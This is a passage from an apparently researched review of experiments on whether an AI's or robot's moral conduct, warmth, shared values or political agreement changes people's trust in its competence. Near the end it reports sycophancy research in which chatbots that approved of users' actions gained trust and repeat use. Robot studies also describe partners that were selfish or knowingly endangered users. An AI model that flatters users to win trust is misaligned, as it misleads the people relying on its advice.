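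A larger worry is that the analysis included only people who passed a test of whether they had noticed which sources agreed with them politically. More than a third of the original participants failed, as did 85 of 186 in the repeat. The test didn't check whether they had noticed how good each source was at the shapes task. Someone who never noticed a source's politics could hardly be swayed by it, so the average effect across everyone who started would probably have been smaller.

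Political agreement is also a poor substitute for good conduct, since a source does nothing admirable by sharing your view of the voting age. Marks and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their result: a halo effect, or a habit of consulting like-minded people. That habit may work well enough in ordinary life, but participants carried it over to a task where it was useless.

### A bonus for good conduct or a penalty for bad

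The experiment had no politically neutral source, so the 12 points could be a reward for agreeing, a penalty for disagreeing, or some of each. The distinction matters for an AI system that nearly always behaves well in front of its users. If people only judge wrongdoers less competent, the system's good conduct won't change how competent they think it is.

Stellar and Willer included a neutral comparison in some of their studies. In the study with the teacher, the researcher and the banker, good private conduct raised ratings by an average of 0.37 points, about a third as much as bad conduct lowered them, and the rise for the banker was too small to distinguish from chance. A larger study of 490 students compared moral news about a man with other good or bad news, such as that he had quickly learned to swim or had failed to. Men who had returned an expensive item that fell into their bag,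 cared for a parent or turned down an affair scored 7.40 out of 10 for competence at their jobs, against 6.63 for men who had learned a new skill. Men who had done the corresponding wrongs scored 4.57, against 6.29 for men who had failed to learn one. Good conduct therefore raised ratings by 0.77 points and bad conduct lowered them by 1.72, though the researchers concede that the moral news was more extreme than the other news.

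The laboratory study is closest to the case of the invoice. Some students read that an experimenter's mistake would have let the man see all the answers, but that he reported it without looking. They rated his competence at 5.18, almost the same as the 5.14 he received from students who had read nothing about his conduct. Stellar and Willer suggest that declining to cheat may not have struck anyone as especially virtuous.

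In the 1980s, John Skowronski and Donal Carlston gave an influential explanation of this imbalance, based on how much an observer can learn from an act. Dishonest people behave honestly most of the time, because it is usually easier and often benefits them, so an honest act is compatible with either kind of character. Honest people seldom steal, so a theft is strong evidence of dishonesty. The same reasoning made the refusal of the invoice weak evidence and compliance strong evidence. The imbalance is reversed for ability, because a strong chess player sometimes blunders but a beginner doesn't play a brilliant game. One impressive performance is therefore better evidence of a person's skill than one good deed is of their character.

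The wider literature mostly supports the claim that negative information counts for more than positive information. Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) reviewed research across psychology and described the pattern as repeatedly confirmed for impressions of people. However, *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* (2017) reports little evidence of the asymmetries the theory proposes.

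*You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (2017) challenges one of the theory's premises by reporting that, for moderate conduct, people think a moral person is more likely to lapse than an immoral person is to behave well. In a hypothetical case where observers think fair people act unfairly 30% of the time and unfair people act fairly 20% of the time, a fair act is 3.5 times as likely to come from a fair person as from an unfair one. An unfair act is only about 2.7 times as likely to come from an unfair person as from a fair one, so good conduct is the stronger evidence. Bad conduct may still be the stronger evidence when it comes to theft and fraud, but not when it comes to everyday decency.

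All of this concerns how people judge someone's morals from his acts. An observer could draw a strong conclusion about someone's honesty and still infer nothing about his skill. So the asymmetry can explain why good behavior would raise judgments of competence only slightly, but it doesn't guarantee that effect.

Two experiments on moral disagreement in politics reach opposite answers about whether sharing someone's moral views makes people trust them more on other subjects. *Disagreement Spillovers*, a working paper by Bonomi (2024), reports surveys of about 6,500 Americans. In the main survey, some respondents read a politician's argument for joining a Pacific trade agreement, and others read the same argument together with his position on abortion. Among respondents who disagreed with him about abortion, support for the agreement was 13 percentage points lower than among people who had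 read only about trade. When he argued against the trade agreement, disagreeing with him about abortion made respondents over 20 points more likely to support it. Agreeing with him about abortion had no detectable effect on how persuasive he was about trade.

The penalty was tied to the speaker, because it disappeared when the two messages came from different people. A speaker whom Bonomi presented as non-partisan still lost more than 11 points of support among respondents who disagreed with his opposition to abortion, so party alone does not explain the penalty. A second pair of topics, adoption by transgender people and tax reform, produced a penalty of 8 points and again no bonus.

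Bonomi argues that Bayes' rule can't easily explain this asymmetry, because a listener who loses trust when she learns that a speaker disagrees with her should gain some when she learns that the speaker agrees. The gain could be tiny if she already expected agreement, but Americans are divided on abortion, so she has little reason to expect it. He proposes instead that a threat to people's moral values makes them think as members of a group and move away from whatever the other side seems to believe, while a speaker who confirms their values has no comparable effect. However, he measured support for policies and did not ask how competent the speaker seemed.

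The other experiment did find a bonus. Mertcan Güngör of UC Irvine led it, and the university describes it in *Why we choose the wrong expert on purpose*. He and two colleagues had 1,776 people read about the author of a best-selling book on abortion. The author was either a physician with years of relevant research or a mechanical engineer with almost none, and was pro-choice, pro-life or silent on the issue. Participants trusted an engineer who shared their view as much as a physician whose view they didn't know. They trusted a physician who held the opposite view no more than they trusted an engineer. They also rated the education of an author they agreed with as more relevant, and the experience as more extensive, than the biography justified.

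The two results may be compatible. Güngör's participants judged an expert on abortion by his opinion about abortion, so anyone who was sure of her own view had some reason to think that an author who shared it understood the subject. Bonomi's respondents had to judge competence on trade from an opinion about abortion. The case of the invoice and the tax deadline falls between these, since both involve the firm's dealings with the tax authorities but only the deadline requires knowledge of the calendar. Readers may also have suspected that the silent author disagreed with them. If so, part of the apparent bonus was relief at finding an author who agreed.

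### What this predicts for displays of good conduct

If people judge machines roughly as they judge one another, which is a separate question, an ordinary refusal should barely raise their opinion of an assistant's competence at tax. The owner probably expected it to refuse, just as Stellar and Willer's students expected a man not to cheat. A refusal should have more effect on someone who had assumed that an AI would help with anything. Unprompted good deeds should also have more effect than refusals, because fewer people expect them, and the prosocial drives that MacAskill and Davidson propose would produce more such deeds. A lapse should lower people's opinion of an assistant's competence more than refusals or good deeds raise it.

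The effect should also be largest for new users, who have little direct evidence of an assistant's competence. Lee and colleagues' participants had evidence of a person's impressive career, and knowing that the person had committed murder barely changed their view of it. A user who has checked fifty of an assistant's tax answers has similar evidence of competence, but most people who ask about a filing deadline haven't checked any.

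Users don't always agree on whether an assistant has behaved well. If it declines to write a political advertisement, some people will find it principled and others meddlesome. If Bonomi's pattern holds, people who find it meddlesome will discount its other advice, and those who find it principled will trust it no more than before, so the refusal would lower trust on average.

None of these experiments can settle whether people raise their ratings of competence too much. Refusing the invoice revealed so little about the man's skill at tax that even a small increase could be too large. But a gain of 0.77 on a ten-point scale of how good he is at his job doesn't translate into a number of correct answers, and participants who gave the higher rating might still have checked his work.

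## Whether people infer an AI's competence from its morals

Participants in all of those experiments judged other people, and people may judge machines differently. A user who sees an assistant refuse to write a false invoice may suspect that its developer added a rule against fraud, in which case she learns nothing from the refusal about how clever the assistant is. Or she may assume that a machine must be quite intelligent to recognise fraud at all, and be more impressed than she would be by a bookkeeper who refused.

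Myers and Everett provide the most direct evidence, from nine studies with 3,895 participants. They preregistered all nine, recording their plans in advance. They were mainly interested in the opposite inference, from an AI's intelligence to its morality, but two of their main studies also tested whether an AI's morality affects how intelligent people think it is.

### OmegaAI and Tom

In Study 1a, 695 people in the UK each read a short description of either a fictional AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Each description said that experts had found one trait, either morality or intelligence, to be extremely high or very low. The researchers told everyone to assume the experts were right. Participants then rated how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they thought OmegaAI or Tom was, answering one question about each on a scale from 1 to 7.

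Participants who read about a highly moral agent rated it as more intelligent than other participants rated a very immoral one. The gap was roughly 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment (partial eta squared = .15, meaning that the description explained 15% of the variation in ratings once other factors were set aside). The gap was smaller for OmegaAI than for Tom. Participants rated the two about equally intelligent when they were highly moral, but rated an immoral Tom considerably less intelligent than an immoral OmegaAI.

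In Study 1b, another 739 people rated either OmegaAI or Tom twice, first after reading that the agent was very low in either morality or intelligence, and again after reading that a breakthrough had rapidly and drastically raised that trait. The breakthrough was a medical discovery for Tom and an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI. When the agent became more moral, participants also rated it as more intelligent, and this time the effect was larger for the AI. If the statistical model treats Tom as the baseline, as the reported standard errors suggest, Tom's intelligence rating rose by about 0.55 points and OmegaAI's by about 1 point.

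Both studies found that people infer intelligence from morality, but their results differ on whether people do so more readily with an AI than with a person. The story about the breakthrough may explain the difference. A machine-learning advance that makes an AI more moral sounds like technical progress that might well make it cleverer too, while a treatment that makes a man kinder doesn't suggest that he will get better at arithmetic.

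### From a description to a refusal

Myers and Everett defined morality for their participants partly as "the ability to make morally good decisions" and "knowing to do the right thing". That ability and knowledge presumably require some intelligence, so the definition already implied some competence. In the invoice example, the assistant had to understand that the firm had never done the work in order to refuse for the right reason. The owner could fairly conclude that the assistant can follow a conversation about billing, but not that it knows the tax calendar.

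The result is also hard to apply because the comparison was with a very immoral agent. Neither study had a group that read about an agent of ordinary or unknown morality, so the gap in Study 1a may be mostly a penalty for bad character, as it was in Stellar and Willer's studies of people. If so, the finding is better evidence of how a scandal would affect an assistant's reputation for competence than of how a refusal would. The owner of the building firm presumably started out thinking her assistant was a normal commercial product, not one that experts had found to be almost without morals.

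She also had to judge the assistant's character from a single act. In these studies, the researchers described the AI's character to participants and told them to treat the description as certain. This is a sensible way to isolate the inference from morals to competence, but it makes the moral evidence far stronger than one refusal could be. It also left participants with almost nothing else to go on, so someone told only that OmegaAI is highly moral had to either use that fact to rate its intelligence or guess.

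People in Study 1b rated an agent, read about one change to it, and rated it again within a few minutes. They may also have guessed that the researchers expected the second ratings to differ, which could have inflated the effect. Study 1a avoids this problem because each person rated an agent only once.

Even a real gain in perceived intelligence might not affect what users do. Myers and Everett acknowledge that they relied on people's reports about hypothetical systems, and they suggest that future studies have participants watch an AI make moral decisions, play trust games with it or take its advice.

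### The inference from intelligence to morals

People also made the opposite inference. In Study 1a, participants thought that highly intelligent agents were more moral than unintelligent ones (partial eta squared .11). In Study 1b, Myers and Everett report that becoming more moral raised an agent's perceived intelligence more than becoming more intelligent raised its perceived morality. However, if Tom is again the baseline, this was true only of him. For OmegaAI, the two effects were about the same size, at roughly 1 point each. Good conduct might therefore make an AI seem more intelligent, which might in turn make it seem even more moral, but none of the studies tested whether this happens.

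Calling an AI moral can mean that it knows what is right or that it cares about doing it. Myers and Everett call these moral competence and moral motivation, and they measured them separately in Studies 2a (353 participants) and 2b (362 participants). They also redefined intelligence as only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Many AI safety researchers accept the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goals. If they are right, greater intelligence in this sense would be no reason to expect better motives.

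Participants expected more intelligent agents to have better motives. In Study 2a, describing an agent as highly intelligent had a very large effect on ratings of its moral competence (partial eta squared .50) and a smaller but still substantial effect on ratings of its moral motivation (.16). In Study 2b, making the agent more intelligent raised its perceived moral motivation by 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. In Study 3, another 365 people, asked directly how greater intelligence would change the agent, expected both its moral competence and its moral motivation to improve.

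The same distinction between moral understanding and good motives would be useful for studying why people infer competence from morals. An assistant that recognises a fraud has shown some understanding of business, which it could lack and still care about honesty. Myers and Everett suggest that people may see moral judgment as natural for humans but as something a machine has to compute. If so, people would take an AI's good conduct as a sign of reasoning power. But no group in these studies read about an AI with excellent motives and only average moral understanding, so it is unclear which of the two makes a moral AI seem intelligent.

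Myers and Everett argue that a halo effect can't be the whole explanation, because a general good impression should raise every rating about equally. Instead, the effects differed between OmegaAI and Tom, and higher intelligence raised ratings of moral competence more than ratings of moral motivation. This counts against a halo effect as the only cause, but it could still contribute, because people can have a general good impression of an agent and also hold specific beliefs about how its traits fit together. The changes that participants read about may also have differed in size, since nobody knows whether going from very low to superhuman morality is as big a step as the same change in intelligence.

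The effects on trust and perceived danger were less consistent. In Study 1b, both kinds of breakthrough made OmegaAI seem more trustworthy, and the moral one had the larger effect. In Study 2b, greater intelligence raised trust in OmegaAI by about one standard deviation but had no clear effect on trust in Tom. Higher morality made both seem less dangerous. Higher intelligence made OmegaAI seem slightly less dangerous in Study 2b, more dangerous in Study 3, and neither more nor less dangerous in Study 1a. Participants in Study 3 expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous, so people who say they trust an AI more may still want to monitor it more closely.

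Study 3 also suggests that participants judged an agent's trustworthiness mostly by its motives. Those who expected the agent's motives to improve more also expected it to become more trustworthy. After adjusting for expected improvement in motives, those who expected a larger gain in moral competence expected slightly less trustworthiness. A rise in trust ratings is therefore poor evidence that people expect an AI to get more answers right.

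### Robots that jump the queue

People who watch a robot act have to infer its character from what it does. In *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots* (Frazier, McCurry and colleagues, 2022), people watched a 30-second video of a wheeled robot. In some videos, the robot joined the end of a queue or pushed in. In others, it entered a lift and stood at arm's length from another passenger or much too close. The 122 people in the analysis then filled in Malle and Ullman's trust questionnaire, which has separate questions about performance and morals.

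The polite robot scored 5.07 out of 7 for moral trust, and the rude one 3.25. The polite robot also scored higher for performance trust, by 5.71 to 4.61, although neither robot had done anything harder than wait in line or take a lift. The gap in performance trust was about 0.8 standard deviations, nearly as large as the gap in moral trust (about 0.9).

Viewers may have inferred competence from conduct here, but they may instead have seen pushing in as a lack of skill, since a robot that pushes in may have failed to notice the queue. Viewers in a pilot study didn't recognise when the robot was meant to be breaking a norm by accident, so they may have had trouble telling rudeness from clumsiness. However, viewers in the main study rated the rude robot's behaviour as fairly intentional, at 5.41 out of 7. The performance score also covers reliability, and a robot that pushes in is arguably unreliable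 however capable it is. The study again had no neutral robot, so the difference may be entirely a penalty for rudeness.

### A selfish robot and a useless one

An experimenter can separate bad morals from bad performance by making a robot fail in two ways that cause its partner the same loss. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Rezaei Khavas et al., 2021) proposed such an experiment, set in a search-and-rescue task. Robinette and colleagues then built a computer game for this kind of comparison. *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, describes and reuses the game.

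The player has 30 seconds to search a maze for gold coins while a robot, Pepper, searches another area out of sight. Each then decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to put the coins towards a team score or keep them. If both share, the game multiplies the two amounts, so the team gets nothing when either contributes nothing. Pepper finds coins and shares them for three rounds. In the last four rounds the team score gains nothing, either because a useless Pepper shares but has found no coins, or because a selfish Pepper finds three to five coins a round and keeps them.

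According to Nagy, Robinette and colleagues found that the selfish robot lost more trust overall. It lost more moral trust, while the useless robot lost more performance trust. Nagy repeated this part of the experiment with about 50 people and found no significant difference in overall trust, but the separate ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 are informative:

| Rating after the game | Useless robot | Selfish robot |
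|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.90 | 5.05 |
| Reliable | 3.61 | 3.26 |
| Ethical | 4.00 | 3.10 |
| Transparent | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| Benevolent | 3.70 | 2.91 |

All of these differences except the one in reliability were statistically significant. Players disliked how the selfish robot behaved but recognised that it was good at finding coins. They had seen its results every round, so they didn't need to guess its skill from its character. As with Lee and colleagues' disgraced professionals, direct evidence of ability seems to have limited the damage from bad conduct. Some damage may have remained. Nobody played with a robot that found coins and shared them throughout, and such a robot might have scored higher than 5.05.

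Players also rated Pepper's performance with a single number after each round, and this cruder measure gave a different result. In the first bad round, they rated the selfish robot, which found four coins, at 4.31 and the useless one, which found none, at 5.45. By the last round, both ratings were about 3.9. Players may have taken "performance" to mean performance as a teammate, which would explain the selfish robot's low rating. But a researcher who had asked only this question might have concluded that selfishness had undermined people's belief in the robot's skill.

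Players seemed more willing to tolerate a useless robot than a selfish one. In the last round, 61% of those with the selfish robot kept their own coins, compared with 22% of those with the useless robot, although sharing had earned both groups nothing for three rounds. Nagy found no significant difference, but the test compared the percentages for each round rather than individual players, so it had little chance of detecting one. Players who keep their coins from a selfish partner are protecting themselves, so this choice doesn't show how skilled they think the partner is.

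Nagy's full experiment had about 200 participants, and in most versions the robot also apologised, made excuses or offered compensation. Selfishness reduced moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than uselessness did. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), the published version, also reports this. The thesis found no difference between the two in performance trust, but this may not mean that a moral failing harms belief in a robot's skill as much as incompetence does. Performance trust is the average of the competent and reliable ratings, which moved in opposite directions in the smaller comparison, so the average may mask two real differences.

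### Owning up to an error

Users also see AI systems admit mistakes, which is good conduct but also evidence against their competence. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues tested such an admission with 44 students in a simulated military mission. A virtual partner, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, led each student through an area with hidden explosives and was supposed to warn of them. Partway through, an explosive went off a few metres ahead.

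The partner then explained what had happened. In one mission, it admitted that it had given bad advice because "my sensor was too weak to detect the explosive". In another, it said that it had chosen the quickest route, despite the danger, because they were losing time. Each student heard both explanations and rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity three times per mission, on a scale from 1 to 5:

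| Rating | Explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Students who learned that their partner had knowingly put them at risk thought it less benevolent than before, but more able. By the end, ratings of benevolence differed by 1.1 points between the two explanations, while ratings of ability differed by only 0.2 and ratings of intelligence did not differ significantly. Students rated human and robot partners similarly, perhaps because both were characters on a screen.

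A strong halo effect should have lowered ratings of ability along with ratings of benevolence. But the explanations also contained information about ability, which complicates the comparison. The partner that took a risk implied that it had been in control, while the one that made an error admitted that its equipment was poor. Students might have lowered the second partner's rating because of its sensor but raised it because of its honesty, and ended at nearly the same rating.

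It seems odd that perceived ability recovered at all after the admission, since a weak sensor is likely to miss the next explosive too. Kox and colleagues suggest that owning up may have made the partner seem aware of its own limits. Some students also blamed the sensor rather than the partner. Or they may have regained some confidence because they had walked on for a while without another explosion. The study can't rule this out, because every group received an explanation.

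The recovery may have been reasonable. An admission of error can justify restoring some trust, as in the tax example, and the students' ratings of ability stayed well below where they had started.

### Competence and closeness

In *Trust Interplay* (2025), Manor, Parush and Erel tested whether a robot's skill affects how people feel about it. They had 30 students solve visual puzzles next to a small robot that looked like a desk lamp. For 20 of the students, the robot pressed a button to give its answer to each puzzle. It was always right for ten of them and mostly wrong for the other ten. For the remaining ten students, it only looked at the screen.

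Seven of the ten students with the accurate robot said they would trust its solution to a difficult task, compared with one student with the inaccurate robot and two whose robot gave no answers. Manor and colleagues call this cognitive trust, which is close to competence trust. They measured it separately from affective trust, which rests on closeness and empathy. Only one of the 30 students said they would trust the robot to be there for them when needed.

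With ten students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on affective trust. Affective trust also differs from moral trust, because someone can believe a robot is honest without feeling close to it. The result therefore doesn't contradict Myers and Everett, whose participants inferred good motives from intelligence.

Manor and colleagues contrast their finding with earlier work in which attentive gestures by the same kind of robot raised both kinds of trust. Participants in that work said a robot that paid attention to them could probably also help with complex tasks. Manor and colleagues suspect that people expect a machine to be competent, so competence doesn't change their wider view of it, but that attentiveness surprises them and makes them reconsider the whole machine. If that explanation also holds for morals, it is another reason to think good conduct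 matters most to users who didn't expect it.

### A generous AI that didn't get the credit

All of these possibilities depend on users noticing that the AI has behaved well and crediting it. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (2025), used an investment game with 675 people to show that this doesn't always happen. In each round, a player asked two candidates a question each, read their replies, and could then give 10 points to one of them. The points tripled to 30, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return. In some groups, half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o.

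The bots returned 19.1 points on average, while the human candidates in the same groups returned 11.4. Players who didn't know the game included bots could have made more by choosing them, and the bots' messages were noticeably longer, but these players invested in humans and bots about equally often. They expected only 13.7 points from the bots. They predicted human candidates' returns accurately in the first round but became too optimistic, and by the last round they expected 13.7 points from humans who returned 9.7. They had apparently noticed that some candidates were generous and concluded that candidates in general were.

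The game measured only moral trust, since a candidate needs no skill to return points and Jiang and colleagues didn't ask how competent anyone seemed. But it measured both expectations and conduct in points, so they could calculate how far people's trust in the bots fell short of the bots' conduct. The other experiments used ratings, and a trust rating of 5 out of 7 can't be compared with anything the robot did.

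In a second experiment, some players could see which candidates were bots. At first these players favored humans, who received 59% of the investments in the first two rounds but only 42% in the last five. By the tenth and final round, players expected 18.2 points from a bot and 13.4 from a human, although they still underestimated the bots by about 2 points. Seeing the bots behave well had raised players' trust in them and made it more accurate.

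## Warmth, shared values and agreement in chatbots

Experiments with chatbots are closer to the owner's situation, asking an assistant about tax, than experiments with a robot that keeps its coins, because participants ask questions, read the answers and sometimes act on them. But few researchers have varied whether a chatbot behaves well. They have mostly varied how congenial it is, by changing whether it has a friendly tone, shares the user's values or politics, or agrees with what the user already thinks.

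The studies have also measured different things. In some, participants rated how much they trusted a chatbot. In others, they chose which of several chatbots to consult. In a few, researchers checked whether participants accepted an answer that the researchers knew was false. Only this last measure directly shows that people relied on a chatbot when they shouldn't have, because a chatbot may deserve a high rating and people can consult one without believing it.

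### A friendly manner

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, compared how warmth and competence affected people's ratings of a chatbot. In total, 115 people had more than 2,000 exchanges with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show one of three levels of warmth (minimal, medium or maximal) and one of the same three levels of competence. Each of these 58 people tried all nine combinations and rated each one on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much ratings rose between the minimal and maximal versions.

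| Rating | Rise due to competence | Rise due to warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.31 | 0.60 |
| Usefulness | 3.02 | 0.53 |
| Similarity to the user | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Human-likeness | not significant | 1.31 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, though this comparison depends on the instructions, since a chatbot told to be incompetent may be further from normal than one told to be cold. Most of the rise due to warmth (0.54 of the 0.60 points) came between the minimal and medium versions, so making an already civil chatbot friendlier added almost nothing. Warmth also made the chatbot seem more useful. Kadambi and colleagues found no sign that warmth's effect on trust depended on how competent the chatbot was, so friendliness apparently raised trust in incompetent chatbots too.

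The other 57 people talked to versions of the chatbot that differed in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed that it understood how the user felt, but not when it claimed to share the feeling.

Too much friendliness can lower trust. For *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) used a language model to write 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot showed one of 13 companion-like behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings, describing emotions of its own or calling the user "my darling". In a study of 628 Americans, these behaviours slightly lowered cognitive trust, meaning willingness to rely on the chatbot for information and as a teammate (β = −0.13). A study of 3,646 people in four countries found a smaller reduction (β = −0.04).

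Claiming a relationship with the user lowered ratings most consistently, and dismissing the user's feelings also lowered cognitive trust. Participants were reading someone else's conversation, and "my darling" may be more off-putting to an onlooker than to a lonely person who has chatted with the same system for months. One of the 13 behaviours, telling users how people ought to behave, was closer to moral conduct. Anthis and colleagues don't list it among the behaviours that changed cognitive trust in the American study. However, their automated check found it in only 56% of the conversations meant to contain it, so this was a weak test.

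*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether a friendly manner makes people accept wrong answers, which neither of the previous two experiments shows. In the study, 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, three of them right and three wrong. Half the participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. All participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

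When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high if it was warm (log-odds difference of 0.72, p = .030). For a typical participant, the statistical model implies that the probability of agreeing rose from roughly 35% to 53%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 3.9 times the odds.

Warmth had nearly the same estimated effect when the chatbot was right (0.66), although this just missed statistical significance. Warmth may have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, which helps them when it is right. Warmth also did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so participants who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

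Warmth also had no significant effect on whether people checked. This depended mostly on personal habit, with 82 participants consulting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. If this is typical, a chatbot's manner may have little effect on whether the owner looks up her tax deadline, but more on what she believes if she doesn't.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) gives some reason to doubt even this. It reports that neither a warm style nor references to the user's background detectably changed reliance, and that an assistant with both was no more persuasive than one with neither. Possible explanations are that praise and tailoring made the assistant seem to be trying to persuade, and that emojis made it seem less competent. Users' agreeableness and knowledge of AI predicted reliance better than the assistant's style did.

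### Moral reasoning and shared values

People can learn little about a chatbot's principles from its friendly manner, but some researchers have varied the moral positions it takes. Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao did this with 447 people in China, as Dolan (2026) describes in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. Participants first spent about six minutes discussing stress with a chatbot that was either warm or formal and efficient. Some then read a life-and-death moral dilemma, and others read a less serious one. The chatbot recommended either causing a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refusing to cause harm.

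A warm or formal style alone had little effect on whether people credited the chatbot with moral agency or moral feelings. People tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy when the stakes were low, but when lives were at stake they credited the formal one with more moral agency and feeling, especially if it recommended accepting harm to one person to save others. Dolan reports no effect sizes, so these differences may be small.

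Participants also attributed slightly more moral feeling to a chatbot that accepted the smaller harm than to one that refused to do any harm. Zhang suggests that they saw its answer as showing concern for saving lives. A principled refusal therefore doesn't always seem more caring, and researchers who want to vary how well a chatbot behaves have to find out what participants consider good behavior.

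People may care more about whether an AI's values match their own. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, the user had to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. A participant who valued caring for others above achievement would see these replies:

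- One adviser recommended the party, because going would show that she cared about her friend.
- Another recommended the party, because going would strengthen her reputation.
- The third recommended staying at home, because caring for a friend over the long run means not overextending herself.

Participants were asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision. 40% of the time, they chose the one that shared their values but recommended the option those values did not favour. 31% of the time, they chose the one that shared their values and recommended the option those values favoured, and 29% of the time, they chose the one that recommended that option but did not share their values.

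This result may not reflect a preference for shared values, because the two advisers that recommended the party differed only in their reasons, and participants chose them about equally often. The most popular adviser may have been chosen because it argued for a less obvious option. An adviser that shared neither the participant's values nor the decision would have helped to separate these explanations, but Park and colleagues didn't include one. They also inferred the "shared" decision from the questionnaire, and some participants may already have wanted to stay at home.

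Whatever caused the preference, it faded when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as responding to a hostile public comment or screening job candidates, and no adviser was reliably preferred. Participants also became less willing to use any adviser as its role grew. Across the same six tasks, they chose no adviser 12% of the time when it would be consulted and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. The share was 27% for drafting replies to friends, though this involved different situations.

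People with stronger values were more likely to refuse help. The third of participants who most clearly preferred one value to its rival chose no adviser in 17% of their choices about consulting, compared with 5% for the third with the weakest preferences. For drafting, the figures were 41% and 16%. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that someone can like how an AI reasons about right and wrong without wanting to hand it a task.

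### Shared politics

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested whether a chatbot's politics affected what people believed after talking to it. They built two fact-checking chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one with left-leaning instructions and news sources and the other with right-leaning ones. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again.

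| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. The chatbots were right about 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the experiment and type of headline, so following them was usually sensible. The researchers didn't choose which verdicts would be wrong, so the chatbots may have erred most on headlines with confusing evidence, which participants might have struggled with anyway.

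Political agreement with the chatbot made little difference to how much participants trusted headlines. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose negligibly more when the chatbot was on the participant's side, and He and colleagues found no such difference for false headlines. Politics mattered much more to which chatbot participants chose in the second experiment, where 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives the right-leaning one. Measuring only these choices would have greatly overstated how much politics affected what people believed afterwards.

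An explicit warning about bias had a larger effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to change each person's mind in a three-round conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had been trained on data skewed towards the other party's sources. The strongest version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

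Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points after the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. People who read it wrote more and argued back more, so they weren't simply ignoring the chatbot.

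The warning may have had more effect than the chatbots' politics because it gave participants a reason to expect slanted arguments about economic policy. In the study by He and colleagues, participants saw only examples of the news outlets each chatbot would use, and they could inspect the sources cited in its answers. The tasks also differed, with participants defending their own opinions in one study and judging headlines in the other.

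In this case distrust made people less likely to accept advice that most economists would consider correct. The strongest warning also lowered general trust in AI chatbots to provide reliable information, but only by 0.10 standard deviations. The experiment shows that people were less receptive to ChatGPT when it seemed to oppose their party. It can't show whether they would be more receptive if it seemed to agree with them, because no one read that ChatGPT favoured their own party.

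### Chatbots that take the user's side

The best evidence that agreement raises trust comes from research on sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute from an online forum, where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI's answer that either defended or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

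Participants trusted the approving chatbot more. On Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, performance trust was 6% higher in the imagined disputes and 8% higher in the live conversations. Moral trust was 6% and 9% higher, respectively. Participants also said they were more likely to use the approving chatbot again for similar questions, by 13% in both experiments.

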